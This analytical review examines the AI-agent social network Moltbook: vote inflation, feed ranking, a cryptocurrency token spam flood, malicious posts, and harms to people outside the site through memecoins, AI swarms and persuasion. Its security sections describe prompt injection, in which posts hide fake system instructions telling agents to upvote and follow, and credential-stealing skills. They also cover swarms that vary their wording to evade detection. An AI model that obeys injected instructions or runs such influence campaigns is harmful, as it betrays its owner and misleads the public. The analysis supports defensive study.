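A post with a false score can still attract attention. An agent that asks for the top posts receives those with the highest scores and cannot tell how the votes got there. During the first fortnight, anyone who could inflate a score could therefore choose what many agents read. False scores also make karma a poor guide for owners who want to know which agents other agents like.

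### Luck, crowding and copying

Authors who joined early received far more upvotes than those who joined later. Price and colleagues divided authors into four equal groups by the time of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per author, and the next three averaged 33, 16 and 1.9. The giant scores distort these averages, but the median also fell, from 21 in the first group to 1 in the last. The researchers say the pattern is consistent with a rich-get-richer process, but note that early authors had more time to collect votes and may have been more skilled.

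Extra time probably explains little of the difference in medians. About two-thirds of the authors posted only once, and if votes arrived as quickly then as they did later, most posts had nearly all their votes within a day.

Crowding is a better explanation for why later arrivals got less attention. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 94.6% of posts in the first three and a half days received a comment. Around February 5, Moltbook told agents to visit every half hour instead of every four hours, and according to *Form Without Function* the share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Agents were writing posts much faster than others were answering them. An agent that joined in the second week would therefore have got less attention than one that joined in the first, even if earlier success brought no advantage.

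The speed of the first comments also suggests that scores mattered little at first. Half of the posts that received comments got their first one within 55 seconds, which left little time to climb a ranking. The agents that wrote those comments most likely found them in a list of the newest posts.

Experiments give stronger evidence that votes attract votes. *Form Without Function* reports that in the 2013 experiment with human comments, one random upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, language models followed visible counts more than people did. Both results make it likely that early luck matters on Moltbook too, but they don't show how much.

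Agents may also crowd around a post without votes to guide them. In June 2026, thousands of short-lived agents began using a small public wiki to help one another through a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) shows that a simple rule, under which agents copy whatever they happen to see, reproduces the heavy-tailed distribution of agents per page, in which a few pages drew far more agents than the rest. The rule doesn't account for how useful a page was, so it shows that a few pages can dominate without being better. Other rules might fit the same distribution, however, so usefulness may still have played a part.

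Another experiment suggests that agents copy without much regard to whether copying helps. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents searched an area for a hidden peak and could imitate one another's guesses. Agents running on a language model copied more than people or any other kind of agent did. But the correlation between how much they copied and how well they did was 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two standard search algorithms. If agents on a forum behave the same way, popularity will be a weak guide to quality even when some posts are clearly better.

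### A simulated network with six different designs

In a simulation, researchers can change the ranking rule and keep everything else the same, which no outsider can do on Moltbook. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) gave 500 agents the characteristics of real respondents to an American election survey, including party, age, religion and interests. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen agent could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another agent. Its feed held ten posts, five from agents it followed and five from others. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and two other models produced similar patterns.

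Three problems appeared. First, agents mostly followed members of their own party. About 92% of links stayed within a party, and the share of links between parties minus the share within them was −0.84. Second, attention was very unequal. The Gini coefficient was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts. Third, more partisan agents had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

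In the feed that Larooij and Törnberg describe, the five posts from outside an agent's network were more likely to appear if other agents had reposted them often. This is a form of engagement ranking, which contradicts their statement that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms or optimisation for engagement. The version that showed those five posts in chronological order is the real test of their claim.

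The table shows how each of six changes affected the most-followed agent and the most-reposted post, averaged over five runs.

| Design | Most followers | Most reposts | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 203 | 243 | – |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 | Partisan agents gained more influence |
| Less-reposted posts favoured | 132 | 121 | No effect on party divisions |
| Posts from the other party favoured | 188 | 181 | Little change |
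| Empathetic and reasoned posts favoured | 168 | 180 | Weaker advantage for partisans, slightly more links between parties |
| Repost and follower counts hidden | 190 | 169 | More following and reposting |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | 200 | Little change |

Putting the newest posts first reduced inequality more than any of the other five changes. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, although agents reposted about as often as before. Some inequality would remain under any design. Posts received an average of 1.1 reposts each, and distributing them at random would still have produced a coefficient of about 0.50. By that standard, the chronological feed removed roughly half of the avoidable inequality in reposts. The researchers described the six changes overall as "modest improvements", which understates the effect of this one.

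The chronological feed did not reduce party divisions, so the researchers are right that these don't depend on engagement ranking. It also strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. The researchers suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is neutral, but they did not test this. A platform that changed its ranking to spread attention more evenly could therefore give more influence to its most extreme members.

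Hiding the counts had little effect in the simulation, which seems to conflict with the song experiment, where visible counts strongly influenced the models. The likely reason is that heavily reposted posts still filled half of every agent's feed even when the counts were hidden. In the song experiment, every agent saw all 48 titles, so popularity could influence them only through the counts and the order of the titles.

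### Simulated users and real ones

There are several objections to using language models in place of people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) review research showing that simulated people vary less than real ones, and that results can differ when researchers repeat the same test. A model that plays a Republican or a Democrat may also exaggerate the role, because its instructions mention the party but little else about the person. This exaggeration could produce much of the party division that Larooij and Törnberg found. They acknowledge the risk of built-in bias and call their findings a starting point.

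The objection is weaker for agent platforms, since their users are language models. A better objection is that most agents on Moltbook don't have the personality of an American voter, so results about political parties have little bearing on the site. Results about feeds and counts should apply better.

Li, Wertz and colleagues ran a larger test with 13,835 simulated users, also played by GPT-4o mini. Each user looked at 20 feeds of 40 real posts from X and could like, comment, repost or follow. The researchers wanted to learn how to get people to engage with reliable news, so they replaced a few random posts in each feed with news and varied how it appeared.

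| News in the feed | Engagements with news per feed |
|---|---|
| No extra news | 0.027 |
| Two posts, random places | 0.227 |
| Two posts, random places, under a celebrity's name | 0.347 |
| Four posts, random places | 0.363 |
| Two posts, first and third place | 1.618 |

Moving the same two posts to first and third place increased engagement about sevenfold, while doubling the number of news posts increased it by only 60%. In the unmodified feed, the first three posts received 70% of all engagement, averaging about 29 times as much per post as the other 37. A post in first place received the same amount of engagement whether or not it was news.

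Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding news to the simulated feed with a field experiment on YouTube. Each percentage point of extra news in the feed raised news's share of engagement by 1.1 to 1.3 points in the simulation, and its share of viewing by 1.4 points on YouTube. These results are close, though the two studies measured different behaviour. There was no comparable human experiment for moving posts to the top of the feed. The researchers warn that this effect may be inflated, because people scroll through a feed while a model processes it as one long text and can give parts of it too much weight because of where they appear.

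That caution applies to the sevenfold increase as a prediction about people. But agents on Moltbook also receive the feed as one long text, so a possible flaw in a simulation of people could be a real cause of unequal attention among agents. GPT-4o mini is an old and small model, and better ones may spread their attention more evenly across the feed. Still, if even part of the effect holds for the models that owners use for routine visits, the order of posts in the feed could matter more than their content.

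### Changing the feed on an agent platform

A newest-first feed would stop old votes from deciding what agents read and would give each post roughly the same exposure. At 10,000 posts a day, a new post appears about every nine seconds, so each post stays among the 25 newest for about 3.6 minutes. If agents fetched those 25 posts once every half hour at random times, each post would reach about 12% of them. If the feed instead showed every agent the same 25 top posts, no agent would see any of the others.

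In a newest-first feed, an agent can get more exposure by posting more often. Ten mediocre posts would reach more readers than one good one, and a script can write ten as easily as one. Moltbook would need strict posting limits to prevent this. Moltbook also lets each agent choose how to sort the feed, so a new default would not affect agents whose instructions ask for the top posts.

Shuffling the results would address the effect of position more directly. Moltbook could choose 25 posts by any rule and send them to each agent in a different random order. No post would then benefit from always being first, and owners wouldn't have to change anything. Shuffling wouldn't help posts that the rule left out, so it would work best with a rule that reserved some places for posts with few votes.

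Showing posts in random order would also produce the evidence that studies of Moltbook lack. If the same post gets far more upvotes when it appears first than when it appears twentieth, its position must be the cause, because nothing else about it has changed. Comparing posts at the same position would show which ones agents prefer, and people could check whether those posts are more accurate than the others. Only Meta can run this test, and it could do so in a few days.

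## Spam, unsafe instructions and attacks among agents

The fifth and last claim in the argument for alarm is that people or other computer systems end up worse off. Agents are the first to face any harm, because they read what strangers post. The clearest case on Moltbook is a flood of cryptocurrency commands that made up 96% of its posts on February 9, 2026, probably driven by money rather than votes. Researchers have also found thousands of posts containing scams or dangerous instructions, but they studied only the posts available for agents to read, not how agents responded.

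### The token flood

A typical post in the flood was a single line of code:

`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) explains how it worked. The line claims 100 units of a token called CLAW under mbc-20, a set of rules that outside developers adapted from a similar scheme on Bitcoin. Moltbook only published the line. A separate website read the posts and credited the tokens to the accounts that had written them. An owner who linked the account to a cryptocurrency wallet could then claim the tokens, which might be worth money, on a blockchain.

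Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 mbc-20 posts on February 9, or 96.0% of that day's posts. Ayan used a separate dataset and a slightly broader definition, which includes commands to launch new tokens, and counted 356,484 out of 371,221.

Other crawls give much lower figures. Chen and colleagues found only 57,113 posts of any kind from February 9, probably because they took their first snapshot that day and missed later posts. *Form Without Function* puts the peak in posting two or three days later, at 148,897 posts a day, perhaps because Moltbook had deleted many of the earlier posts before the paper's crawl. The two high counts are more credible, since a crawler can easily miss posts but is unlikely to record posts that never existed.

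Apart from the flood, only about 14,700 posts appeared that day, so an agent that fetched the 25 newest posts would have found one ordinary post among them on average, and its owner would have paid for a model to read the other 24. Agents that asked for the top posts would have seen much less of the flood. The commands also appeared in 47 of the 160 communities that Feng and colleagues classed as unrelated to cryptocurrency. By March, according to Ayan, agents were publishing ordinary posts about as fast as token posts.

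### A loop, a script or an incentive

An engagement loop, a script and a financial incentive would each leave different traces in the data. The table compares these traces with Ayan's figures on token posts from the site's first two months.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement loop | Token posts attract attention, and agents then write more of them | 8.2% of token posts got a comment, compared with 61.3% of other posts |
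| Script | Uniform text from accounts that do little else | Half of token posts had 78 characters or fewer, and 64% of all authors posted nothing else |
| Financial incentive | Posting follows a token's price and stops when its supply runs out | Posts earned tokens, but the study does not compare posting with prices or supply |

The lack of comments is strong evidence against an engagement loop. Votes also didn't affect payment, since the outside website credited tokens for the command itself. Owners who wanted tokens had a good reason to script the posting. On February 9 alone, 73,750 accounts posted for the first time, and many of their owners had probably set them up to collect tokens.

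Imitation among agents explains very little of the flood of token commands. If agents had picked up the habit from the feed, many that started with ordinary posts should have moved on to token commands. Only 2,580 are known to have done so, about 4% of that group, and some of their owners may have changed their instructions. Another 3,562 agents moved from token commands to ordinary posts.

Imitation among owners may explain more. People who saw others collecting tokens could have joined in, especially if the price was rising. That would also be a feedback loop, but driven by money rather than upvotes.

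Hourly data on prices and remaining supply would help separate these explanations. If commands for a token stopped soon after its supply ran out, the people behind them were responding to the payment. If the commands continued for days, scripts were probably running unattended. Finding out whether a language model wrote any of the commands would require logs from the owners' machines.

### What the complaints achieved

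Some agents objected to the flood. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed it in ordinary language, in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. Of these, 305 were complaints, 217 of them direct (one read "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam") and 88 milder. Among the communities that discussed the flood, complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 that had received token posts and in 30 of the 60 that had not.

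The researchers call this norm enforcement across community boundaries. But a complaint enforces a norm only if it changes someone's behaviour, and the main analysis doesn't test that. The data contain roughly 597,000 mbc-20 posts, or nearly 2,000 for each complaint. Many of the accounts that posted only token commands may never have read the forum.

Token posts became rarer after February 9, but Moltbook was also deleting them, and it changed its rules on February 14. Token posts later increased again. *Form Without Function* reports that cryptocurrency's share of posts in m/general rose from 15.1% in the week before February 25 to 53.1% in the week after. Any norm the complaints had established did not last the month, and on this evidence the complaints did not reduce the number of token posts.

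A better test would compare communities that received similar numbers of token posts, some with an early complaint and some without. If the same accounts returned less often to the communities with an early complaint, the complaints might have worked.

*Form Without Function* found no sign that agents enforce norms, which seems to contradict Feng and colleagues. The findings differ partly because the complaints about mbc-20 were separate posts, while *Form Without Function* compared comments with the text they answered. It used a classifier trained on human arguments, which labelled only 0.01% of these pairs as disagreement. The classifier probably misses a lot of disagreement, because Feng and colleagues rated several percent of comments as openly hostile to another agent.

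### Risky instructions and warnings

Agents also respond to each other's advice. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 early posts for instruction words such as "run", "must" and "how to". They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained at least one of these words, and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. They also sorted comments by keyword. Comments with phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" were more common under these posts than under others, and insults were rare under both.

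The 18.4% figure measures how often agents give advice, not how often the advice is dangerous. "You should rest" and an order to install unknown software both score above zero. The keyword method can also mistake agreement for criticism. If one agent writes "This weather skill steals passwords, so you must delete it," and another replies "Yes, very unsafe," Manik and Wang's method would count the reply as a warning against the post, although the reply agrees with it.

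The sample of comments is also small. It contains 5,712, about one for every seven posts, whereas Chen and colleagues found an average of more than 30 comments per post at the time.

Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agents followed an instruction, and they have no data on whether warnings stopped any from doing so. A warning could protect an agent that later fetches the whole thread, because the agent would have both the instruction and the warning in its context. But an agent that fetches only a list of posts would get the instruction without the warning.

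*When Agents Talk*, by the security company 10a Labs, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days, and the model rated 18.3% of them harmful. Most of these, 12.9% of all posts, were "manipulative", meaning they used tactics such as flattery or fear. The researchers warn that the classifier may overcount this category, where human reviewers disagreed with it most. Another 3.7% were insulting or hateful, and 1.5% (3,378 posts) were malicious. A security expert reviewed the malicious posts.

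The malicious posts included financial scams, requests for secret keys, untrusted skills to install and commands to run on the owner's computer. Some offered free access to an AI model through a stranger's server, which could then record everything the agent sent. The two largest groups, fake trading signals and false predictions that civilisation would collapse, were not attacks on agents.

If the 1.5% of posts that are malicious were evenly mixed into the feed, an agent that read 25 posts per visit would come across at least one on about 31% of its visits (1 − 0.985²⁵).

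A very small number of accounts can also produce much of the harmful material. On January 31, two accounts, which the researchers think one person controlled, published 7,179 spam posts, about 17% of all the posts that *When Agents Talk* rated harmful. Of these, 4,999 appeared in a single minute. One of the two campaigns hid fake system instructions in its posts, telling agents to upvote and follow, so that the spammer could collect votes without having to write anything agents would like.

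### Whether hostility spreads

Feng and colleagues call hostility contagious because 13.7% of comments under hostile posts are hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Divisive subjects could produce much of that gap by attracting both hostile posts and hostile comments.

*Form Without Function* makes it possible to estimate how much. It rated 35.6% of posts and comments about politics as toxic, compared with 5.4% of those expressing abstract viewpoints and 0.5% of those about technology. Suppose that every comment stays on its post's topic but that the post's tone has no effect on it. If *s_k* is topic *k*'s share of all posts and comments, and *h_k* is the toxic share within that topic, the chance of a toxic comment under a toxic post is

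Σ *s_k* *h_k*² / Σ *s_k* *h_k*.

With the study's nine topics, this gives an expected toxic comment rate of 5.8% under toxic posts and 2.0% under other posts. Toxic comments would therefore be about 2.9 times as common under toxic posts even if agents never reacted to each other's tone. Feng and colleagues found a ratio of 3.8.

The comparison is rough because the two studies labelled hostility differently. Comments often stray from the post's topic, which would reduce the topic's influence. But the nine topics are very broad, and narrower ones would probably explain more.

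Hostility among the agents did not keep escalating. Feng and colleagues found that most hostile comments got no reply, and that the replies were mostly neutral. *Form Without Function* reports that about 70% of toxic comments appeared under posts not labeled toxic. To test whether hostility spreads, researchers could copy the same thread many times, give half of the copies a hostile first comment and half a neutral one, and compare what agents write next.

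### Prompt injection and the exposed database

Agents are more vulnerable than people to a post that asks for a password. The post has to persuade a person, but an agent may mistake it for an instruction from its owner, because both reach the model as text in the same context. Developers train models to follow instructions, and no model can distinguish its owner's instructions from others with complete reliability. An agent that makes this mistake acts with whatever access its owner has given it, which may include email, files or money. It may also save the instruction in its notes and follow it again on later visits.

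Votes could make this worse if a post tricks some of the agents that read it into upvoting it. The post would rise in the feed, more agents would read it, and some of them would upvote it too. This feedback loop would not require any agent to like the post or learn from its own scores. The campaign of January 31 tried to collect votes this way, but *When Agents Talk* did not measure whether any agent obeyed.

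Attackers can also target agents through skills, the bundles of instructions and optional scripts that agents share. Willison notes that skills can be used to steal their users' cryptocurrency. An agent that installs a skill because a popular post recommended it may run a stranger's code.

Moltbook's own security was also poor. The database that Wiz found open to outsiders in January exposed millions of API keys, which agents use as passwords. Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* points out that anyone with these keys could impersonate agents and inject prompts directly. An attacker could therefore have posted as an agent with high karma, which would have made karma unreliable as a sign of trust.

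After the February outage, agents needed new login details, which made the old keys useless but could not undo anything the agents had already read or saved.

Leaked secrets in the posts themselves seem to be a smaller problem. *Form Without Function* searched about eight million posts and comments and found 114 strings that looked like keys, login tokens or passwords. None proved valid, although the researchers could not check every kind and some may have expired. The paper describes such strings as widespread, but it found only about one per 70,000 posts and comments.

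### False, copied and useful posts

*Form Without Function*, *When Agents Talk* and the study by Feng and colleagues all label large numbers of posts, but none of them checks whether the posts are true. A polite, well-written post about something that never happened would pass as harmless in all three.

Chen and colleagues came closest to counting useful posts. They classed 14.8% of posts in the first eleven days as "procedural", such as tutorials and build reports, and the share rose to 18.3% in the week ending February 16. But they identified these posts by keywords such as "how" and "built", and did not test the instructions.

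Fact-checkers could verify some of the posts. For example, the agent that warned about the weather skill reported scanning all 286 skills on a sharing site and finding one that stole credentials, and anyone could have repeated that scan. By checking 400 randomly chosen posts, fact-checkers could estimate the share that are false to within about five percentage points, but they would probably have to mark many, such as agents' stories about their owners, as impossible to verify.

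Copying is common and easier to measure. Feng and colleagues found that 30.4% of posts had a title that appeared at least three times. Token commands alone made up more than half of the posts, so this figure must exclude many nearly identical posts with rarer titles.

Comments are repetitive too. Ayan found that 3,504 posts held 52.8% of the comments collected, mostly short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots. Outside the token posts, comments were slightly closer in meaning to the posts they answered than to random posts (similarity of 0.18 versus 0.12). *Form Without Function* found no argumentative link in 64.6% of the pairs it examined. These results can both be right because a comment can stay on the subject without supporting or disputing anything.

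### Whether moderation works

Moltbook deletes posts, limits new accounts and writes rules into the instruction files that agents fetch. Deletion has worked best. Chen and colleagues compared their crawl of February 9 with one a week later and found that 57,093 posts had disappeared, of which 86.8% matched their list of spam words. They infer that Moltbook deleted the missing posts. Between the two crawls, the share of spam among posts from February 7 to 9 fell from 62.6% to 1.0%.

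The other 7,524 missing posts may have been another kind of spam or ordinary posts that Moltbook removed by mistake. The word list could also misclassify posts such as complaints about the flood, which would probably contain the listed words "mint" and "token". Comments per post kept falling even after the spam was deleted.

Written rules had less effect. *Form Without Function* reports that cryptocurrency posts in m/general fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, after Moltbook told agents on February 14 not to post them there. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that all other posts in m/general fell by about 79%, so the rule can explain only a small part of the drop. This is probably because the rule was a sentence in an instruction file, which agents may fetch and obey but scripts that post token commands never read.

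A posting limit for new accounts also failed to prevent the flood. From February 8, Moltbook allowed each new agent three posts in its first 24 hours. The next day, 73,750 accounts posted for the first time. Within the limit, they could still have published about 221,000 posts. New agents that week averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, which means many exceeded the limit.

The effect of the arithmetic puzzle is harder to judge. *Form Without Function* dates the puzzle to February 25, although *When Agents Talk* puts it in early February. In the week after February 25, posts flagged as spam in the data rose from about 1,000 a day to 4,900, and the researchers conclude that the puzzle did not reduce spam. However, a post is supposed to stay hidden until its author solves the puzzle, and the share of posts still awaiting a solution rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. If Moltbook did hide those posts,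 agents may have seen less spam even though the crawler collected more.

Moltbook could remove a good deal of harmful content by acting against a few accounts. *Form Without Function* reports that ten of 30,528 accounts produced 20.5% of the content rated toxic, manipulative or malicious. Some of them repeated almost the same text thousands of times, which software can detect easily. A single plausible post containing a false claim or a dangerous instruction is much harder to detect, and agents almost never downvote such posts.

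## Effects on people outside the platform

Most people who have heard of Moltbook know it from a screenshot on X, a news story or a cryptocurrency token that uses its name. Posts from the site have misled people in these ways, and some buyers of the token almost certainly lost money. This harm did not depend on agents adapting to votes, because people chose which posts to spread and traded the token themselves. Agents that write for a human audience and adjust to its likes could do more damage, but it is not known whether any on a large platform already do.

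In the table, a route is documented if somebody has recorded an effect on people outside the site. It is plausible if there is evidence for its separate steps, and unsupported if a necessary step has no evidence.

| Route to people | Grade | Must agents adapt to engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged posts that spread as screenshots | Documented | No |
| Speculation in the MOLT token | Documented, but nobody has counted the losses | No |
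| Leaks of owners' personal data | Documented | No |
| An agent that promotes something to people | Documented (Truth Terminal, 2024) | No |
| Accounts that adjust their posts to people's likes | Plausible | Yes |
| Posts written to influence future models | Plausible | No |
| AI accounts that change election results | Unsupported | Not necessarily |

Leaks of personal data are the simplest example of an effect on people outside the platform. The database that Wiz found open held about 35,000 email addresses, and *Form Without Function* notes that Moltbook's feed also contains both owners' personal data and agents' credentials.

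### Screenshots read as a conspiracy

TechCrunch described a viral post that encouraged agents to create their own end-to-end encrypted language. Someone who saw only that post could think machines were planning to hide from people. Karpathy, Musk and PauseAI all treated the site as a sign of growing machine independence, although people had probably staged many of the posts that caused the excitement.

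Sharing also distorted outsiders' picture of the site. By Ning Li's count, manifestos against humans made up 0.43% of posts before the February outage, so a visitor who read 25 random posts had about a 10% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9957²⁵). Someone who followed the story through screenshots could easily have seen several manifestos and no other posts. The people who chose the screenshots amplified the manifestos, and Moltbook's ranking may have had little to do with it.

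DL News' *What is Moltbook?* reported that Moltbook's account on X had 217,000 followers in early February, but could not verify Schlicht's claim that "millions" of people had visited the site. These measures of attention don't show how many people believed the posts or did anything differently because of them.

Some people made the opposite mistake of dismissing everything on the site. The technology journalist Mary-Ann Russon called the posts "fake" because she thought the bots were copying Reddit posts from their training data. This differs from the complaint that people wrote the posts, and an agent that imitates Reddit can still pass on a dangerous instruction.

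### The MOLT token

MOLT is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency token that people trade because of a joke or a trend, usually with no business behind it. It appeared alongside Moltbook and rose by more than 1,800% within 24 hours. The rise sped up after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on social media. DL News reports that the token's market value reached $93 million before the price fell 75%.

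Agents' posts probably did little to attract buyers to the MOLT token. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found only 35 posts that explicitly discussed MOLT among 137,485 on the site. Buyers had more visible prompts elsewhere, including a post about the launch from the official X account of Base, the network that hosts the token, and a listing on a cryptocurrency exchange. *Agents in the Wild* calls MOLT the platform's native token, but DL News could not confirm that Moltbook's team launched it or had any connection to it.

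By the end of April, Zerion's price page *Moltbook (MOLT)* listed what appears to be the same token at a market value of $1.41 million, 98.5% below the peak. Bitquery's *MOLT (Moltbook) Token on Base* showed a somewhat higher price a few days later. If the number of tokens had not changed, $1,000 worth bought at the peak would have been worth between $15 and $27 at these prices.

The fall in market value doesn't measure what buyers lost. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, including tokens that nobody bought at that price. Suppose a developer creates 100 tokens at no cost and sells one for $1, which gives them a market value of $100. If the price then drops to zero, the market value falls by $100, but the only buyer loses $1.

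A blockchain records every trade, so analysts can measure traders' losses. Fortune (2025) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis did this for President Trump's memecoin and found that 813,294 wallets had lost a total of $2 billion in 19 days. That is about $2,460 per losing wallet. Nobody appears to have published a similar count of losses for MOLT buyers.

### Truth Terminal

An earlier agent, Truth Terminal, addressed people directly. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, created it, and it began posting jokes and musings about existence on X in 2024. According to the journalist Burt Helm, it had only a few dozen followers until Marc Andreessen followed it and began chatting with it. On July 9, 2024, Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address that the agent had posted.

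That autumn, somebody else created a memecoin called GOAT, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reports that within about a week, GOAT's market value was just under $300 million and the bot's wallet held more than $500,000 in cryptocurrency. An agent's post can therefore come just before a large movement of people's money. It is unclear how much the endorsement contributed, since traders were also reacting to a good story and a famous investor.

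The bot was less independent than the story suggested. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) reports that Ayrey admitted the bot often relied on human discretion, and that neither he nor the bot had created GOAT. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* calls the bot "semi-autonomous" and says Ayrey had an approval role. If he could choose which posts appeared, he could have been the one who learned what the audience liked.

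The feedback loop that formed around the bot Truth Terminal involved human users. The bot suggested a token that people could buy only if they had engaged enough with the bot. According to The Defiant, users then began "farming" interactions with it in the hope of qualifying. They changed their posts to suit the bot, but the press coverage doesn't show whether it adapted its posts to them.

MOLT was already rising when Andreessen followed Moltbook's account, but Truth Terminal had almost no audience until he noticed it. An agent with a few dozen followers is unlikely to move a market, however well it adapts, unless someone with a large audience draws attention to it.

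### Accounts that learn from people's likes

The best-known forecast of adaptive accounts is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and need little human oversight. The agents can also work across platforms and adapt in real time to engagement and people's responses.

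The swarm's operator, or the agents themselves, would try several versions of a message, see which got the most engagement and spread that one across thousands of accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that such a swarm might run "millions of micro-A/B tests", each comparing two versions of something on different people. They present this as a projection, based on evidence that models can already do the separate parts. El and Zou's training on simulated likes shows that one of those parts works, but it involved no real audience.

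Suppose 1% of viewers like a post, and a better version would raise that to 1.1%. An operator would need about 163,000 views of each version, or 326,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Who runs the test | Views per day | Time for one test |
|---|---|---|
| One account, four posts a day, 100 views each | 400 | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 such accounts that pool their results | 400,000 | About 20 hours |

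By pooling, a swarm could therefore learn in a day what a lone agent might never learn. But a million tests of this kind would need 326 billion views, or about 4.6 billion even if every better version doubled the rate of likes. Software can write the variants almost for free, but people still have to look at them, so human attention would limit how fast a swarm could learn.

A swarm that copied its most successful message to every account would also be easier to detect. Platforms find coordinated accounts largely by looking for suspicious similarity, and Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to evade detection by varying their language and timing. Copying would undo some of that variation. The swarm could copy only the argument and change the wording, but then it would be harder to tell why the original worked.

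Researchers lack a measured case of these feedback loops affecting people outside the platform. To establish one, they would need to show that automated accounts saw their likes or views and changed their later posts as a result, and to measure how many people those posts reached. Outsiders can often count the likes, but only the operator has the agents' prompts and notes.

Schroeder and colleagues also describe a network of pro-Kremlin sites, known as Pravda, that duplicates articles across hundreds of poorly designed web domains with few human visitors. The network is probably aimed at software that collects training text for language models, which could later repeat the articles' claims to their users. This is a deliberate campaign and a stronger threat than ordinary Moltbook posts that end up in training data.

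### What AI can persuade people to do

The best evidence on how strongly AI can influence people comes from conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

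The table shows how far each group of people moved participants' attitudes, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

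The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards but did not become significantly more persuasive.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

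AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Most posts on X are short, so an agent there may be no more persuasive than a skilled person, though it could post far more often.

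These experiments measured persuasion without a feedback loop. The models received no feedback on their performance, and nobody retrained them on the conversations that persuaded people. Across the conditions, the number of factual claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in attitude. These results suggest that an agent that learned from which conversations changed people's minds would have a reason to make more claims but little reason to check them. However, this is a correlation, and the researchers did not deliberately vary accuracy.

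### Why past influence campaigns achieved little

The strongest objection to the swarm forecast is that earlier campaigns reached few people and had no visible effect on them. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite the large operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

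The two sides disagree about what held the operation back. Schroeder and colleagues blame the cost and slowness of human staff, which AI would remove. They also note that the agency wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout might miss. But cheaper writing would help much less if the real limit was that most people never saw the posts or had already made up their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues support this explanation, pointing out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its power to persuade them, and that AI doesn't obviously overcome limited attention or existing attitudes.

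The effects on attitudes had mostly faded by the follow-up survey in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

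If an operation got 1% of a country's adults to have such a conversation, and they reacted as the paid participants did, the national average attitude would shift by about 0.13 points on the 100-point scale that day. After ten months, the shift would be about 0.02 points. A campaign in the final week might affect the result of a very close vote. A larger effect would require reaching many more people or talking to the same people repeatedly, and it is unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

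A swarm could still succeed. The 2016 operation is one case from before language models could hold a conversation, and finding no effect does not prove there was none. But the forecast depends on AI solving the problem of reaching people as well as that of writing, and the evidence so far is mainly about writing.

### Whether readers notice

Readers can protect themselves by recognising false claims, or by recognising that an agent is writing and trusting it less. The first defence looks weak, because in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

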